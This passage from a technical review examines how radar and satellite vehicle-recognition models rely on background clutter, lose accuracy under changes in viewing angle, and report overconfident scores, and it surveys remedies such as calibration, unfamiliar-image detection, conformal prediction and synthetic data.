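Radar supplies its own illumination, so the effect of the sun's position can't be confused with that of viewing angle, as it can in optical images. Most public tests of vehicle recognition use one of two radar image collections, MSTAR or ATRNet-STAR. In both, a network can score surprisingly well with the vehicle blanked out, so high accuracy at familiar angles is hard to interpret.

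### MSTAR and its standard test

MSTAR contains images of ten military vehicles: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States collected them in the 1990s with an airborne radar at a resolution of 0.3 m, covering all sides of the vehicles in azimuth steps of about 1°. More than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR*.

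In the standard test, with training images at a depression angle of 17° and test images at 15°, deep networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as approaching saturation. Accuracy depends somewhat on which images a study uses. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) reports an average of 99.1% across methods when the images show only one vehicle for each of two of the vehicle types, and 96.5% when they show several for each.

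For larger changes of angle, models in the survey trained on images at 17° averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° and 76.32% at 45°, although the survey's individual results give slightly lower averages of 96.4% and 73.2%. These scores are less impressive than they look because the test has only three vehicles (a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun), so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

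Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, trained networks on MSTAR with some labels deliberately made wrong. With 20% wrong labels, an ordinary network scored 86% on the standard test, which has ten vehicle types and an angle change of 2°, and 91% on a test with four types and a change of 13°. The larger angle change made less difference than having six fewer types to choose from.

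### The ground around the vehicle

A radar image of a vehicle also shows the ground around it, which radar engineers call clutter. In MSTAR the ground is all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect its echo. Each vehicle type tends to have similar clutter in the training and test images, so a model can learn a background shortcut, using the grass to tell the types apart.

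Shaya recounts that the problem has been known since 2004. In a later experiment, a trained model's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers blanked out the ground, and to 27% when they blanked out the vehicle instead.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter to measure how much each part contributed to the model's score for the correct vehicle. They replaced different combinations of the three with random noise, recorded how the score changed, and averaged each part's effect across all the combinations using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. In eight networks, clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the total. Its share was largest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also had the highest test accuracy, so high accuracy did not mean that a network relied less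 on clutter. Evening out the brightness of the clutter between vehicle types reduced its contribution, but large networks still used its texture.

Shaya tested the shortcut with ConvNeXt-Small, a larger version of the same network, pretrained on everyday photographs. Each result is an average of three training runs. In both training and testing, Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, perhaps with the tips of some long shadows. The model still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With only the central 64 by 64 pixels visible, it scored 98.5%, close to the 99.1% it reached on full images, so the vehicle is enough for a high score.

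Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* that two older networks did best on MSTAR when trained on the vehicle alone, and did worse as more of the background became visible. Shaya's network did very slightly better with the background. The studies used different networks and crops, which may explain the disagreement.

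### A larger dataset with the same shortcut

A team at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. The team used a drone to image 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. The drone imaged them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The published total of 194,324 images includes each one twice, in two coordinate systems. Shaya used the 97,375 images in ground coordinates.

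The dataset's basic test draws training and test images at random from the same conditions. Shaya's model scored 90.8% on full images and 87.3% when given only an 80-pixel square around the vehicle. With that square blanked out, it still scored 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. Vehicles in this dataset are not always centered, so Shaya also checked whether the position of the blank square could identify the vehicle. A model given only the position scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%.

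Part of the 63.3% probably comes from the random split. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, which differ in the direction the radio waves vibrate, and the dataset stores each one as a separate image. Shaya trained on about 30% of the collection. If the split treated every image separately, about 65% of the test images showed a view that also appeared in the training set in at least one other polarization. A model could therefore do well by recognising particular patches of ground from the training images.

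Shadows may also have helped. At a depression angle of 15°, a car 1.5 m high casts a 5.6 m radar shadow, which can extend beyond the blanked square and reveal something about the car's shape.

Little of this background information is useful in a new setting. Shaya trained the model on sandstone and bare soil and tested it in the city, factory and woodland:

| Visible part of the image | Familiar settings | New settings |
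|---|---|---|
| Full image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new settings, the model did better without the background, so the background had been causing errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. One reason may be that the "vehicle only" square was still mostly ground, because a typical vehicle's box measures 45 by 45 pixels and fills about a third of the square. Buildings and trees also change how the vehicle itself looks, through shadow and layover, and blanking out the surroundings can't undo that.

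*ATRNet-STAR* reports similarly low scores on the dataset's own benchmark. Networks that use ordinary brightness images scored between 12.9% and 33.6% in the new settings. The best was HDANet, which learns to mark the vehicle's outline as well as name its type.

### Radar foundation models

ConvNeXt first learned from photographs, so a model that first learned from radar images might be expected to pay more attention to the vehicle. *SARATR-X* (2024) introduced such a model and reported good results on a range of radar datasets. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images by hiding parts of each image and making the model predict what was missing. Shaya then trained it on the same labelled images as ConvNeXt:

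| Test | Visible part of the image | ConvNeXt-Small | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Full image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR | Background only | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| ATRNet-STAR, basic test | Full image | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, basic test | Background only | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new settings | Full image | 22.8% | 16.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new settings | Vehicle only | 30.8% | 26.1% |

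On full images in familiar settings, the two models look equally good. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 4–6 points more accurate, and this held in every training run. Shaya suggests that predicting the hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about terrain texture, but did not test this explanation. The ranking in new settings is less certain, because SARATR-X scored slightly higher than ConvNeXt in the *ATRNet-STAR* benchmark (19.5% against 16.5%). In both studies, SARATR-X failed on most images from new settings.

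Newer radar models change the training task in ways that might reduce reliance on background. *SAMBA* (2026) hides strongly reflecting regions, mostly parts of vehicles and other objects, more often than background. After further training on one labelled image per vehicle, it scored 89.6% on MSTAR, compared with 85.2% for SARATR-X. But the background can also raise an MSTAR score, so this result doesn't show whether the model relies on it less. In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) train their model to predict structures at six scales instead of raw pixel values, to keep it from learning speckle, the random grain in radar images. They report leading results across twelve benchmarks. Testing both models with the vehicle blanked out would show whether either change reduces the reliance on background.

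### Angle gaps with a fixed amount of data

To measure the cost of a new depression angle, Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR, and tested it at the angles left out. Each of the 14 combinations had 230 images per vehicle type, including a tenth held back for checking. Adding an angle therefore never added data. With a single training angle, the accuracies were as follows (figures in brackets are for held-back images at the training angle itself):

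| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Across all 14 combinations, it averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya summarises this as a loss of 15–20 points for every 15°, but the loss over the first 15° is larger. With one training angle, average accuracy fell 29 points, from 87% at that angle to 58% at a gap of 15°. Some of this drop may be because the held-back images were too easy, since many probably had near-copies in other polarizations among the training images.

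The same gap in viewing angle can also reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Models transferred well between 30° and 45°, with 71–72% accuracy in both directions, but reached only 42–50% between 45° and 60°. Shaya suggests that shadow, layover and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles. Geometrically, this is true of layover but not of shadow. The layover of a 3 m truck changes fastest at steep angles, growing by 2.2 m between 45° and 60°. Its radar shadow shrinks by only 1.3 m over that range, compared with 6.0 m between 15° and 30°. Changes in which surfaces reflect strongly may account for the rest of the drop in accuracy, but nobody has separated these effects.

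In all six pairs of angles, training at the steeper angle and testing at the shallower one worked better than the reverse. The computer-generated cows showed the same asymmetry, probably because a high camera captures surfaces on several sides at once. That explanation is weaker for radar, because the strength of an echo depends heavily on the exact angle of a surface. The similarity between the radar and cow results may therefore be a coincidence.

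### More training angles

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not raise accuracy on average. At a 15° gap, accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Shaya concludes that adding angles leaves fewer images at the nearest angle, where they would be more useful.

The individual results suggest that it matters where the extra angle lies. In four cases, two training angles lay on either side of the test angle:

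| Tested at | Trained at | Better of the two angles alone | Both angles, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 15° and 45° | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| 30° | 15° and 60° | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| 45° | 15° and 60° | 49.8% | 56.9% |
| 45° | 30° and 60° | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In all four cases where the test angle lay between the two training angles, the pair did better than either angle alone. The gains of 0.3 and 0.6 points are small enough to be chance, but the gains of 3.3 and 7.1 are well above the usual variation between runs. In the eight cases where both training angles lay on the same side of the test angle, the pair always did worse than the better single angle, by up to 7.6 points. With a limited number of images, it therefore seems better to train on views both steeper and shallower than the expected angle than on views from only one side. However, four favourable cases from one dataset are weak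 evidence for a general rule.

Madan and colleagues had found clearer benefits from varied training data, but their models had already been trained on other objects seen from the test viewpoints. In Shaya's angle tests, the training data included no vehicles at the test angle.

### Checks against other results

Shaya is the study's only author, and the angle tests use one network and one training recipe. *ATRNet-STAR* provides a useful check from another team, which trained ConvNeXt on 24,361 images taken at 15°, nearly three times as many as Shaya used. That model scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°, compared with 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4% for Shaya's.

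The two sets of results show nearly the same decline and give a hint about the effect of the fixed data budget. With the larger training set, accuracy was 9 points higher at the smallest angle gap, 4 points higher at the middle one and no higher at the largest. The comparison is imperfect because the training recipes also differed, but it suggests that more images from a familiar angle do little for accuracy at a very different one. Neither study tested whether additional angles would help more if there were many more images at every training angle.

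After training at 15°, the ten classifiers in *ATRNet-STAR* were only 8.1% to 21.3% accurate at 60°. The two that used the full radar signal, including its phase (the timing of the waves within each cycle), did worst over the 30°, 45° and 60° tests combined, although they had done comparatively well in new settings. *ATRNet-STAR* states that phase is more sensitive to a change of angle. Detectors, which also had to find the vehicle in a larger image, reached an average precision of at most 9.9% at 60°.

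Azimuth gaps reduced accuracy even more. The ten networks trained on azimuths from 0° to 60° averaged no more than 29% accuracy on the other directions. Among those directions, all ten did best between 300° and 360° and worst between 240° and 300°. If a vehicle looks the same on its left and right and azimuth is measured from its front, the 300° to 360° range is the mirror image of the training range. Coverage is worth checking by azimuth as well as depression angle, since a dataset can include every depression angle and still miss one side of a vehicle.

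Changing the radar's frequency band or polarization reduced accuracy much less than changing the viewing angle. ConvNeXt scored 88.4% when it trained on one frequency band and was tested on another, and 83.1% when the polarization changed.

### What a small change costs

A 2° change in viewing angle appears to reduce accuracy very little on MSTAR. Accuracy was 99% on full images, but that result alone isn't enough evidence because the training and test images share the same grass, which raises the score. The 98.5% accuracy on images cropped to little more than the vehicle is better evidence, though the crops still included some ground.

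This may be partly because a vehicle has many reflecting parts. The echo from a flat panel depends sharply on angle, but the vehicle's corners are less sensitive to it. MSTAR's training images also show each vehicle at hundreds of closely spaced azimuths, so a network trains on many versions of the vehicle's reflection pattern. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless warn that even relatively small changes in azimuth or depression angle can alter a target's strongest reflections.

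The two datasets give very different answers for moderate changes. Their scores are easier to compare after a correction for guessing:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

When accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the survey averages on MSTAR's three-vehicle test are 0.97 for a 13° gap and 0.64 for a 28° gap. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's rescaled averages for a single training angle are 0.57 at 15° and 0.38 at 30°.

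The amount of data is unlikely to be the main reason, because the MSTAR test has about 300 training images per vehicle and Shaya used 230. MSTAR's three vehicles are of quite different kinds, while ATRNet-STAR includes 13 cars, some close in size and shape, and its images come from several settings. A system may therefore still be able to tell a howitzer from a scout car after a change of angle that would leave it unable to tell one small car from another.

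ATRNet-STAR has no gaps smaller than 15°, so nobody has measured how much accuracy falls on it with a gap of 5° or 10°. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 87% to 58%, it would drop about two points per degree, or about ten points for a 5° gap. But the real curve could be flat at first and then steep, or the other way round. It is also unclear how well these numbers apply to satellites, since the drone flew at only 120–400 m.

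### When one vehicle is missing from the library

In the tests so far, either every vehicle had training images at the test angle or none did. In practice, a reference library of known vehicles usually has most of them at most angles, with some gaps. To imitate this, Shaya trained models at two angles but gave ten of the 40 vehicle types images at only one of them. The other 30 types had the same total number of images, divided equally between the two angles. Shaya then tested all the types at the angle that the ten were missing, and repeated this with different groups until every type had been missing once:

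| Angle available for the missing types | Test angle | Accuracy if no type has the test angle | Missing types, when the others have it | The other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Adding training images of other vehicles at the test angle made the types missing at that angle harder to recognise. The missing types had as many training images as before, so a lack of data about them can't explain the drop in accuracy. Shaya attributes it to the model learning to treat the appearance of an angle as a clue to the vehicle's type. During training, every image at 60° shows one of the 30 complete types. A model that rules out the other ten whenever an image looks like a 60° view makes no mistakes in training, but it misidentifies those ten when they appear at that angle.

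The model's mistakes fit this explanation. At a 45° gap, it labeled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 complete types. These errors made up about 98% of its mistakes on those images, compared with about 77% if the mistakes were random. At a 15° gap, they made up 84% of mistakes, so the effect was much weaker when the available angle was close to the test angle.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In the 60° test, accuracy averaged about 54% across the 40 vehicle types, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. But accuracy on the types missing those images fell by more than half, and in one group of ten it was only 2.7%.

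The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used one way of grouping the vehicles and three pairs of angles, and results varied considerably between groups. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only the model's predictions, not its confidence in them.

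## Why a model can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar view

Recognition software usually reports a confidence score with each answer. The way the model calculates this score determines whether it is low for an unfamiliar view, as a user would expect when the model has little evidence for its answer.

### From scores to confidence

A formula called softmax turns a classifier's scores, one for each class it knows, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

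confidence in a class = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a model knows three classes and gives an image these scores:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 4.0 | 54.6 | 90% |
| Truck | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7% |
| Bus | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3% |

Only the differences between the scores affect the result. If every score were 10 points lower (−6.0, −8.5 and −9.5), the model would still report 90% for the launcher. Low scores for all three classes might mean that the image resembles none of them, but softmax discards that information. The 90% reflects how high the launcher's score is relative to the scores for "truck" and "bus", not how familiar the image is. Even for an image of a barn, the confidences for the three vehicles would add up to 100%.

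An odd image can also raise the model's confidence. If the image doubles every score, to 8, 3 and 1, the model's confidence that the object is a launcher rises from 90% to 99%.

Training doesn't correct a model's misplaced confidence about unfamiliar views. The usual error measure is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the right label, which is 0.105 at 90% and 0.010 at 99%, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores even after the model gets the labels right. Training calculates this error only on the training images, so it doesn't penalize high confidence on views missing from those images. Some detectors score each class separately, which allows all the confidences to be low at once, but their training doesn't include the missing views either.

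### The Air Force test

The best-known example is a US Air Force test that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program was first given one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile, then had to recognise several missiles in another sensor's near-vertical views. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

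The test can't show how much of the failure came from the viewing angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. Going from an oblique to a near-vertical view replaces most of the visible surface of a tall object, and the second sensor may have had different pixels or even a different kind of signal, so the change was larger than the article's phrase "a subtle tweak" suggests. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, and the account doesn't include the sample size, the method or the definition of a correct answer. If the test had only 20 images, five correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from 9% to 49%. Even 49% is far below 90%, so the overconfidence would remain.

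Retellings have made the test sound more general than it was. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the system scored about 25% "in real conditions" but omits the change of sensor and angle. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* misreports the target as a surface-to-air missile and the confidence as a "90% confidence interval", a statistical term for a range of values.

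Simpson blamed the training data. Better data would probably have raised the model's accuracy, but the model could still be just as overconfident about the next unfamiliar view. The test is only an illustration, and published experiments provide stronger evidence.

### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the two figures in each bin:

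calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If Simpson's 90% was the average confidence and all the answers fell into one bin, the error in the Air Force test was |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. Spreading the answers over several bins could make it larger but not smaller.

Calibration error measured over all images can hide overconfidence on slanted ones. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its prediction for each of 1,000 images, 900 near-vertical and 100 slanted. If it gets 855 of the near-vertical images right (95%) and 45 of the slanted ones (45%), its overall accuracy is 90%, so its calibration error is zero overall but 0.45 on the slanted images alone.

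Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how calibration changes when satellite images get worse. They took 16 image models, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and tested them on four datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, average accuracy was 84%, and calibration error was below 0.04 both for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for those pretrained on everyday photographs. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and calibration error rose to 0.40 for the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. At the highest level, errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, so the Air Force figure of 0.65 is not unusual for a severe shift. Almost every model was overconfident.

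Lehmann and colleagues found that models pretrained on satellite images changed their internal descriptions of an image less than other models did when the image got worse, and that their confidence hardly responded to the changes that did occur. This may be because a classifier that receives nearly the same description gives nearly the same confidence. The evidence is only a correlation, and one model, Panopticon, was the least overconfident even though its descriptions also changed little. If the explanation is right, training a model to ignore changes in viewing angle could also remove the signal that a view is new.

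The study shows that overconfidence is common when satellite images change, but it did not vary viewing angle, so it does not measure how fast overconfidence grows with each degree of tilt.

### Why a correction fitted on familiar views fails

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before softmax. With T = 2, the launcher's scores become 2.0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the model's confidence drops from 90% to 68%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels on a set of labelled images kept out of training.

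T therefore depends on the images used to choose it. If a model is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence on oblique views, the best T for those views is about 1. The correction then barely changes the model's confidence on near-vertical views, even if it is right on only 25% of them. A T chosen for the near-vertical views would make the model underconfident on the oblique ones. With three classes, no T could lower the model's confidence to 25%, because the top class always has a confidence of at least one third.

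Lehmann and colleagues set T with 400 clean images per dataset. This improved calibration on clean images, but under the middle level of cloud, calibration error rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the models pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. A developer could fit a separate T for each range of angles, but that takes labelled images from every range, which the developer doesn't have for views missing from the data.

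### Asking several models

An ensemble averages the confidences of several models trained from different random starting points. If one model assigns the launcher 90% confidence and another assigns it 10%, the average of 50% indicates doubt. This works only if the models disagree when they are wrong. Models that learned from the same images often make the same mistakes, as in the Atlanta competition, where the top five entries mostly found and missed the same buildings.

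Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers for each image model, which gave a partial improvement at the middle level of cloud. For one model, Prithvi-v2-300, the ensemble lowered the calibration error by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the highest. All five classifiers used the same underlying image model, so the predictions of fully separate models might differ more. The researchers also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes predictions from many possible classifiers at once. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised the calibration error on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108.

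Hao and colleagues come closest to measuring how uncertainty varies with viewing angle. Their model for the Atlanta images estimates how noisy each pixel is. It also runs 50 times with different parts of the network switched off, and the spread of the answers indicates the model's uncertainty. In one example scene, estimated noise rose strongly between 7.8° and 54° off-nadir, while the spread rose less. That is reasonable because the model had trained on all the angles, so the 54° view was hard but familiar. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at an angle missing from the training set.

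### Detecting unfamiliar images

Softmax discards information about familiarity, so another approach looks for it earlier in the network. A detector can take the new image's internal representation (the list of numbers from which the classifier computes its scores), measure its distance from those of the training images, and flag the image if even the nearest one is far away.

Researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested this on radar images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles at depression angles of 13.5° to 16.5°, with strong random noise added. They set the detector to flag about 1% of images like those in training. Results for the four copies they examined closely were:

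| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, 13.5–17.5° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged the 30° images as unfamiliar, but its flags were little help in predicting whether the network could identify them. The copy of the network with the most flagged images at 30° also had the highest accuracy there, 81%. Across all 50 copies, the correlation between accuracy at 30° and the share of images left unflagged was 0.02. The detector also flagged many simulated images only because they lacked noise, although the lack of noise did not reduce the networks' accuracy.

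The flags were more useful within one set of images. On real images near the training angles, each of the four copies was 10 to 24 percentage points more accurate on unflagged images than on flagged ones. The 30° set is also small, with 114 images of two vehicle types. Even so, someone using the copy with 81% accuracy would have had to check 109 of the 114 images, even though that copy had already identified about 80% of those 109 correctly.

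How well detectors work on optical satellite images also depends on the kind of change. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the model's internal descriptions of them and a sample of unlabelled images from the new conditions. They report the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 1.00 for a change from floods in Nepal to floods in the American Midwest and 0.89 for a change from Western to Eastern Europe. When they left highways out of training, it scored 0.56 on highway images, perhaps because roads also appear in images of other classes. None of their 17 tests isolated viewing angle.

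Zhou and colleagues list both uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the directions for future work in radar recognition.

### Giving several possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of labels and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. For a 90% guarantee, developers take labelled images that the model was not trained on and find the confidence threshold that the right label reaches in 90% of them. If that threshold is 5%, the software lists every class with a confidence of at least 5% for each new image. In the earlier example, it would list launcher and truck, but not bus.

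The guarantee assumes that the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. If a new angle often pushes the right label's confidence down to 2%, the list will often omit that label. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can also fail when only the proportions of the classes change. This would happen if a developer calibrated a system on images full of launchers and then used it to search an area with almost none.

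*Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) tested versions of the method on everyday images. When the data shifted, one version nearly met its guarantee by listing many more labels, while another kept its lists short but missed the right label more often.

Doula (2026) proves a limit in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*. Suppose a method has no labelled images from the new conditions and makes no further assumptions about them. To keep a 90% guarantee in every possible case, its lists must, in the worst case, contain at least 90% of all classes on average. For the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR, that is an average of at least 36 labels per list.

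Useful methods therefore add an assumption. Doula uses unlabelled pairs of images that show the same place through two sensors, and trains a network to translate labelled images from the first sensor into the style of the second. In a test that went from radar to optical images, its lists of possible labels were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. They did so 89% of the time and averaged 1.04 labels. A large measured mismatch between translated and real images triggered a cautious correction, which raised the 89% to 99.9% and the average to 2.5 labels. The Atlanta dataset already contains such pairs for buildings at different angles. Pairs for vehicles are harder to get, because a vehicle may move between the two images.

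*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) describes another method, which draws on several labelled collections and uses the one with the most examples similar to the new image. Its guarantee covers only kinds of image that at least one collection could contain, so combining a 15° collection with a 30° one would give no guarantee for images taken at 60°.

### Refusing to answer

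A simpler precaution is to accept only confident answers and send the rest to a person. This works on clean satellite images because the errors are mostly among the less confident answers. Lehmann and colleagues excluded the 10% of images on which each model was least confident. The resulting gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the simulated damage increased, and became slightly negative for the most overconfident models.

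Part of this decline is arithmetic. When a model is right on 34% of images, skipping 10% of them raises its accuracy to only 38%, even if every skipped answer was wrong. But the researchers also scored how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at every possible cut-off, and the error on this measure rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud.

In the Air Force test, a rule that accepted answers above 80% confidence might have let most of the errors through.

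### Comparing the new angle with the training angles

All these methods try to infer from the image or the model's output that something has changed. For viewing angle this is partly unnecessary, because the operator usually knows where the sensor was. Shaya proposes a rule that needs only this information. For each vehicle type that the image might show, the software computes

angle gap = smallest difference between the new image's angle and any training angle for that type

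If the gap is large, the image goes to an analyst, whatever confidence the model reports. For a new image at a depression angle of 60°, the gaps might be:

| Vehicle type | Training angles | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° | 0° |
| Bus | 15°, 30°, 45° | 15° |
| Launcher | 15° | 45° |

Software that checks the gap only for the type the model names can miss errors. If the model calls the launcher a truck, the software accepts the mistake because the truck's gap is zero. Shaya's experiment with a partly filled library suggests that this would happen often. At a gap of 45°, the model labeled about nine in ten images of the missing types as types that had training images at the test angle, and the software would accept all of these. It would send the rest to an analyst, although the model had identified most of them correctly.

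The software therefore has to check every type that could be present, which can create a lot of work for analysts. If even one launcher were known only from 15°, the software would send every 60° image to an analyst, including images of vehicles that the model has learned well at that angle, which Shaya's model identified correctly 69% of the time. Operators could reduce this work by ruling out types that they know are not in the area, but ruling out a type that is present would bring the original problem back.

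Shaya did not test the rule, and the right limit for the gap is unknown. On MSTAR a 2° gap did little harm, while on ATRNet-STAR a 15° gap lowered average accuracy to 57%, so a sensible limit for similar radar systems is probably between the two. One limit may not suit all angles, since models transferred much better between 30° and 45° than between 45° and 60°. The rule also treats a single training image as full coverage, so it needs a minimum number of images per angle.

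The rule would probably have caught the Air Force failure, in which the view went from oblique to near-vertical. It is much weaker for azimuth. The image's metadata gives the compass direction of the sensor but not the direction in which a vehicle is facing, so the software has to estimate whether the image shows the vehicle's front or side. That estimate can fail on the same unfamiliar views. The sun's position is easier to add for optical images because it can be calculated from the time and place. Training images without recorded angles, such as those from Google Earth, can't be used in the comparison.

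The software does not detect changes unrelated to angle. Shaya's model lost most of its accuracy when the surroundings changed, and a raised launch tube or a camouflage net can alter a vehicle's appearance even at a familiar angle. A detector of unfamiliar images might catch some of these cases, but it would also prompt many unnecessary checks. If a vehicle type is missing from the library, the software cannot compute a gap for it, and the model will label it as some other vehicle.

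## How well the remedies work

Sending unfamiliar views to an analyst limits the damage from a gap in the training data but doesn't close it. To close it, developers can add real or artificial views, or make better use of the images they have. How much this helps depends on why performance dropped. On the Atlanta images, missing views explained a little under half of the drop. The rest occurred because some images are harder even for a model trained on them.

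### Collecting more real views

The first few real images of an object improve accuracy the most. In *SAR-NeRF* (2023), a standard network trained on four images of each of ten MSTAR vehicles identified 60% of test images. It reached 85% with 12 images per vehicle and 98% with 36. *ATRNet-STAR* reports a similar pattern on a mixed set of 50 vehicle types. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the training set grew by the same factor, so each equal gain required more images than the one before.

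Those images take a lot of labour to produce. For *ATRNet-STAR*, eight people collected data for six months, and 14 labellers and two inspectors worked on the annotations for about four months. If everyone worked full time, that is about 112 person-months, or almost three for each of the 40 vehicle types, and the dataset covers only four depression angles. Since extra angles did not help on average in Shaya's fixed-budget tests, a small budget is probably best spent on images taken close to the angle at which the system will be used.

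Satellites that can tilt supply many angles quickly. The pass over Atlanta produced 27 views in five minutes, and a parked truck would not have moved in that time. Satellites that return every day, as the Pléiades Neo pair can, photograph a site from a different position each time, though always in morning light. *SatDepth* notes, however, that because of how operators run high-resolution satellites, some differences in track direction are common in its image pairs and others are rare. It fills in the rare ones by rotating images, which imitates a satellite turning about its line of sight but does not reveal any side of an object that the original image missed.

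Collecting images from many places and seasons does not guarantee a wide range of off-nadir angles either. The real images in RarePlanes, an aircraft dataset hosted by AWS, cover 112 places in 22 countries, camera azimuths in all directions and sun elevations from 11° to 79°, but their off-nadir angles go no higher than 29.6°.

### Rendering aircraft

A renderer starts from a 3D model of an object and computes how it would look from a chosen angle in a chosen light. The labels come free, because the software knows where it put everything. For RarePlanes, the company AI.Reverie rendered 50,000 images with about 630,000 aircraft at 15 simulated locations, in sun, cloud, rain and snow. The researchers then trained the same detector in three ways and tested each version on real images:

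| Training images | Finding aircraft: AP50 | Finding aircraft: stricter score | Telling three sizes of civil aircraft apart: AP50 | Telling sizes apart: stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.8% | 73.3% | 92.2% | 68.2% |
| Synthetic | 87.0% | 54.9% | 59.1% | 35.9% |
| Synthetic, then about 10% of the real ones | 95.3% | 69.2% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The stricter score averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Training on synthetic images alone lowered AP50 by 10 points for detecting aircraft and by 33 points for classifying them by size. The synthetic-only detector also misidentified snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles as aircraft.

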